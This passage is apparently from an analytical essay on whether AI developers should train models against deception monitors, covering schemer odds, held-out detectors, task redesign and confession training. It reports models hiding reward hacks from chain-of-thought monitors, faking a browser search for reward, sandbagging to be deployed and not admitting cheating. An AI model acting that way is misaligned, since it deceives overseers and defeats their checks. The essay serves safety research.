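The essay's example starts with a developer who has several finished versions of a model, and whose monitor catches about 60% of them scheming. The developer assumes that at most 10% are strong schemers, which leaves 30% aligned. R must then be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3:

| | Aligned | Weak schemer | Strong schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against the monitor | 30% | 60% | 10% |
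| Training with R = 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| Training with R = 1 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| Training with R = 3 | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| Training with R = 6 | 95% | 0 | 5% |

At R = 1, training favors neither outcome, as happens when honesty and concealed deception earn the same reward. Training then makes an aligned model much more likely, but it also raises the chance of a strong schemer from 10% to 25%. For single answers under a KL penalty, the earlier odds formula gives R = exp(−g/β), which is 1 when deception brings no gain and less than 1 when it brings any. To reach R = 3 at β = 0.1, concealment would have to lower the model's reward by about 0.11 more than deception raises it.

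The rule implies that the more scheming a monitor catches, the more cautious the developer should be about training on it. If the monitor had caught only 6% of the versions and 90% were aligned, any R above 1.07 would be enough. The source of the examples also matters. A thousand examples from one version may reflect a single bad run, whereas examples from many versions suggest that this way of training often produces schemers, some of which might become strong schemers under pressure.

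R is hard to measure because nobody can count the strong schemers. The 10% in the example is a guess based on what current models can do. One commenter pointed out that developers can't build a strong schemer to practice on either, since anyone who knows a model is scheming has already detected it. The essay suggests building several monitors with unrelated errors, training against some of them and using the others to look for remaining schemers. Another commenter doubted that enough such monitors exist, and warned that a company has a strong incentive to declare success once its most obvious measurement shows nothing wrong.

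Even with a perfect held-out monitor, the developer would have too little data, because R compares the results of complete training runs. At R = 1, ten runs would produce an average of 2.5 strong schemers with the penalty and one without it. Chance could easily create or hide a difference that small. The author admits that the formula replaces an impressionistic judgment about whether to train with another about how well the training will generalize.

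### Starting again instead of correcting the model

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott proposed an example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes, to show that selecting models with a detector differs from training them on it. Suppose that a developer's ideas for training produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and that a test gives the right verdict on 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. A hundred runs would turn out like this:

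| | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aligned models | 9 | 1 |
| 90 misaligned models | 9 | 81 |

If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, the aligned share may stay at 10%. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbor, with nearly the same weights, that is just as misaligned but passes. Gradient descent would then probably move the 81 failures to such neighbors. He concedes that he has not proved this, since a penalty might also change the path training takes.

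Discarding failures leaves the odds between aligned models and undetected misaligned ones roughly unchanged, so R is about 1. Turning the 81 failures into passes lowers R to about 0.1. Even if the developer discards failures and starts again, half of the models that pass are misaligned in ways the test can't see. Starting again is also expensive. Only 18 runs in 100 pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete runs on average to get one that passes.

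One objection to starting again is that training attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first attempt fails and the second passes, the chance falls to 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. MacDermott agreed that starting again helps only if some ideas work and others don't. He expected such a mix to be common, because some attempts will probably go wrong even if alignment is easy.

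The starting figures may also be too optimistic. If 1% of runs produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several tests could make up for one weak test. Passing five tests of that quality would raise the chance to about 24% if their errors were unrelated.

Repeated selection can also overfit to the test, because developers choose their next idea based on the results. MacDermott accepts this but notes that, in ordinary machine learning, selecting models on a test spoils it much less than training on it does. A developer who retrains ten times gets ten results from the test, while a detector used in a modest reinforcement learning run may produce 50,000.

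Training on the test could still be better than discarding the models that fail it, if the penalty also makes models more likely to be aligned. Suppose that training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but taught every misaligned model to pass. The test would then be worthless, but the developer's first model would be more likely to be aligned than one chosen by discarding failures. The earlier example shows how a penalty can waste a good test, but whether it does in practice depends on how the penalty changes the models.

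### What the two sides disagree about

In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stated the best-known rule against training on detectors. He wrote that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the techniques they use to analyze that method. He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those analysis techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving. His argument holds even if evasion is unlikely. If training on a probe produced an honest model nine times out of ten, the developer still couldn't use that probe to recognize the dishonest one.

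John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on output as well. He thinks RLHF fixes some visible problems while rewarding bad behavior that looks good, so the remaining problems are harder to find and correct. He would rather learn how networks represent concepts and write the intended goal directly into the model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* questions whether anyone can do this, and adds that a model that keeps learning might distort the goal its developers had written.

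Bronson Schoen gives a reason to treat output and internals differently. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the model's reasoning, and then the activations behind that reasoning, but a developer who trains on activations has nothing further back to check. Schoen also expects laboratories to adopt any technique that works unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and he thinks this burden of proof should be reversed.

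Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on using model internals in training. He argues that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, so the question is which stand-ins are safe to use. Internals might reveal things that behavior can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it thought someone was watching. He replied to Schoen that "internals" covers many tools. If training makes linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may keep working when a probe for another fails. He also thinks nobody has yet shown that tools for reading internals do anything important besides detecting misuse, so it is unclear how much developers would lose if training broke them.

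Byrnes only partly sides with Nanda. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he agrees with Mowshowitz about language models and defends only research on the brain-inspired design described earlier, which separates beliefs from desires. He cites human compassion as evidence that such a design can work. People feel for a friend they believe is suffering even when they can't see the friend, so the brain's reward must respond to something inside its learned model of the world. He concedes that these social instincts often fail. A commenter suggested applying such rewards only to the weights that hold a network's desires, but nobody knows whether language models have separate weights for them.

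*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further than either and tentatively favors training on some detectors, perhaps many, provided they are varied and developers keep others out of training. It argues in part that some of the evidence for evasion comes from setups that made evasion easy. In the OpenAI study where a coding model learned to hide its hacks, the monitor read the model's reasoning but not its code edits. OpenAI chose this setup to isolate the effect on the reasoning, but it also let the model escape the penalty just by leaving the hack out of its reasoning. If the monitor had seen the edits too, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both places.

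Training on detections has also had some positive results. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, FAR.AI researchers put deception probes into the reward for coding tasks in which models learn to hardcode the test answers. Some models learned to justify the hack in words that no longer triggered the probe, and in others the internal representations shifted. With a large enough detector penalty and a strong enough KL penalty, the models became honest. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations. The model hallucinated less, and the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. Honesty is unusually easy in that task, since a model that doesn't know something can say so, and this may be why the model didn't learn to evade the probe.

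Both sides accept that training on a detector can teach a model to evade it. They disagree about how often this happens when the model is capable of honesty, and about whether training on one detector also makes other detectors less reliable. Experiments could settle both questions for a given model and task.

They also differ on how much safety comes from monitoring. *Should you train against the monitor?* treats this as the main issue, and gives only about a 35% chance that training against the monitor is right if a developer could deploy just one model. The example with 60% weak schemers shows why monitoring matters. At R = 1, training leaves a 25% chance of a schemer, which the monitor will never catch. Without training the chance is 70%, but the monitor catches the weak schemers. If catching them always prevents the harm, the only danger is the 10% chance of a strong schemer, and the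 developer shouldn't train. If nobody acts on the alarms, training is far better. The two options are equally risky when catching a weak schemer prevents the harm 75% of the time, because 10% + 0.25 × 60% = 25%.

### Taking away the gain

Instead of penalizing deception, a developer can lower g by changing the task so that deception no longer increases reward. This removes the incentive even for lies that no detector would catch.

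In *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 李 describes one of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed, a case from September 2026 where this might have helped. A model finished a coding task, uploaded its answer to the internet, and then pretended to have found the answer with its browser to earn the reward. OpenAI said it was strengthening the penalties for such behavior. If the training environment instead blocked uploads, or gave no credit for pages the model had created, the pretense would earn nothing even if it went unnoticed.

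In the earlier KL example with β = 0.05, removing the gain of 0.5 would cut the share of concealed lies from 99.6% to 1%.

But removing the gain only restores the tie, so a model that often lies when training starts will keep lying unless the developer also adds a reward that a liar can't get, such as one for checkable evidence. Developers also can't remove gains they don't know about, and some gain will usually remain wherever nobody can check the model's own account.

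### Keeping some detectors out of training

A developer can keep a detector out of training and use it afterwards to reject a deceptive model. How much this helps depends on whether the detector catches deception that the training detector missed. Because the held-out detector doesn't affect the reward, it doesn't change the odds that training produces an honest model rather than one that conceals its deception better.

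Suppose training at R = 1 has left a 75% chance of an aligned model and a 25% chance of a strong schemer, and the held-out detector never flags an aligned model. If the detector catches 80% of strong schemers, a model that passes has about a 6% chance of being one. If it shares many of the training detector's blind spots and catches only 30%, the chance is about 19%. We can't tell these two cases apart from the held-out detector's score on ordinary lies, because the relevant lies are the ones that got through training.

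Nanda suggests a way to keep the detector used in training separate from the one used to check the model afterward. If a developer trains against a fixed probe, a new probe fitted to the finished model will probably still work. He worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, which might produce a model that no probe can read easily. But refitting would probably also make the probe a more effective training signal.

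Detectors can also become less accurate even when the model isn't trained against them, as the probe on the logic puzzles did. In the FAR.AI coding experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe penalty lowered the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, as the models came to represent hardcoding as honest. A new probe fitted to examples of hardcoding from that task scored 1.00, so the information needed to detect it was still there. But fitting that probe required labeled examples of the behavior the older probes missed, and no such examples exist for a kind of deception that nobody has noticed.

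A held-out detector can become less reliable if a developer uses it too often. Each time the developer rejects a model, adjusts the training and tries again, the next attempt reflects some information about what the detector misses. Keeping one detector only for the final decision would avoid this, but if a finished model failed that test, the developer would have to discard it.

### Acting on the cause

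A detection also provides information about why the model deceived, which penalizing the model does not use. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists about ten responses other than a penalty, several of which can apply to the same case.

The simplest option is to leave flagged answers out of training. In the earlier group of one honest report, one concealed lie and two open lies, the penalty led training to reinforce the honest report and the concealed lie equally. If the developer drops the two flagged answers instead, the remaining two receive the same reward and training reinforces neither. Dropping flagged answers sets λ to zero without rewarding open lies. But it doesn't make open lies rarer, and if lying raises the reward by 0.5, training still favors the concealed lie over the honest report.

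Filtering can also fail for less obvious reasons. In one experiment, researchers let a model learn to hack its rewards, removed the hacks from its output and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still hacked, possibly because the data carried traces of the first model's habits that the filter couldn't detect.

Other methods try to make the model more likely to be honest before any reward is applied. A second model could describe a detected lie at several levels of generality, from "claimed the tests passed" to "reported success without checking". The developer would turn these descriptions into written principles and train the original model to follow them. The principles would also cover lies that the detector misses, so this might reduce concealed as well as open deception, though that is more a hope than a finding. Redwood Research warns that if training away reward hacking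 turns out to need very many examples, developers shouldn't be optimistic about training away scheming, for which they may have only a few.

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer explicitly asks for the bad behavior in the training prompt, so that the model learns to connect the behavior with the request and behaves better when nobody asks for it. The developer doesn't need to know which answers were deceptive. The drawbacks are that the model may misbehave more during training, and that an honest answer disobeys the prompt but still earns a reward.

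When the detected behavior is scheming rather than sloppiness or reward hacking, the same author would usually not deploy the model. Even then, developers can use the caught examples to search old logs for earlier attempts that nobody noticed, or to check whether a newly trained model still cooperates with such an attempt.

### Rewarding admissions separately

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty in a separate statement. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the *confession*, after its answer. In it, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether it did, and notes any doubts. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and receive another for admitting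 it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should favor honesty even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. For a reward of 1, the gain g from tricking the grader is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Now suppose that the judge accepts a false denial in the confession 50% of the time and a true admission 90% of the time, because the model can then point to the exact line where it cheated. The gain from lying in the confession is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.

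OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. It learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count was, and the judge increasingly accepted these answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

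Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all its answers, so the share of its misbehavior that went unconfessed was higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have left 22% of its misbehavior unconfessed. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to admit that this had made it fail an objective. But confessions got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. The model admitted that its answers were wrong, but often didn't admit that it had answered wrongly in order to be deployed.

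It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in the original model's failed confessions, so the training may have taught it to be more thorough. A fairer test needs a model that lies when asked about its behavior. Such models exist. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it.

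In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) started with a model that lied about its hidden objectives and trained it to report its own lies. The training data consisted of factual questions that the model answered falsely half the time, each followed by a truthful reply about whether it had lied. This training raised the F1 score for uncovering the hidden objectives through questioning from 0 to 0.98. The F1 score combines the share of objectives uncovered with the share of alarms that are correct. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that, as a side effect, the model then makes more factual mistakes on similar questions.

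The benefit of such training may not come from having a separate channel. A group at Anthropic trained a model to report honestly on itself, which raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% in five unfamiliar settings. Giving the model an output block reserved for honest statements did no better, and it told the same lies inside the block as outside it.

Confessions also work least well on the misbehavior that detectors are most likely to miss. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains what it did, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands and marks the confession as wrong. The model is therefore safer confessing only to a few trivial faults. A penalty for omissions could reverse this, but only if it were more than 50 times the loss from a misunderstood confession. If the judge could never notice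 the tampering, no penalty would be enough. One of the OpenAI researchers replied that they were exploring heavier penalties for omissions and judges with more computing power than the model they assess.

OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior, not to prevent it, and leaves the reward for the original deception unchanged. If a developer instead subtracts λ = 3 from the reward for every deception the model admits, and an honest confession earns 1, the model does better by staying silent whenever the judge is likely to miss the deception. Even dropping confessed answers from the training data would create a weaker form of this incentive, because training would still reinforce the deceptions the model didn't confess. Developers can more safely use a confession to find and fix the flaw that let the deception earn reward.
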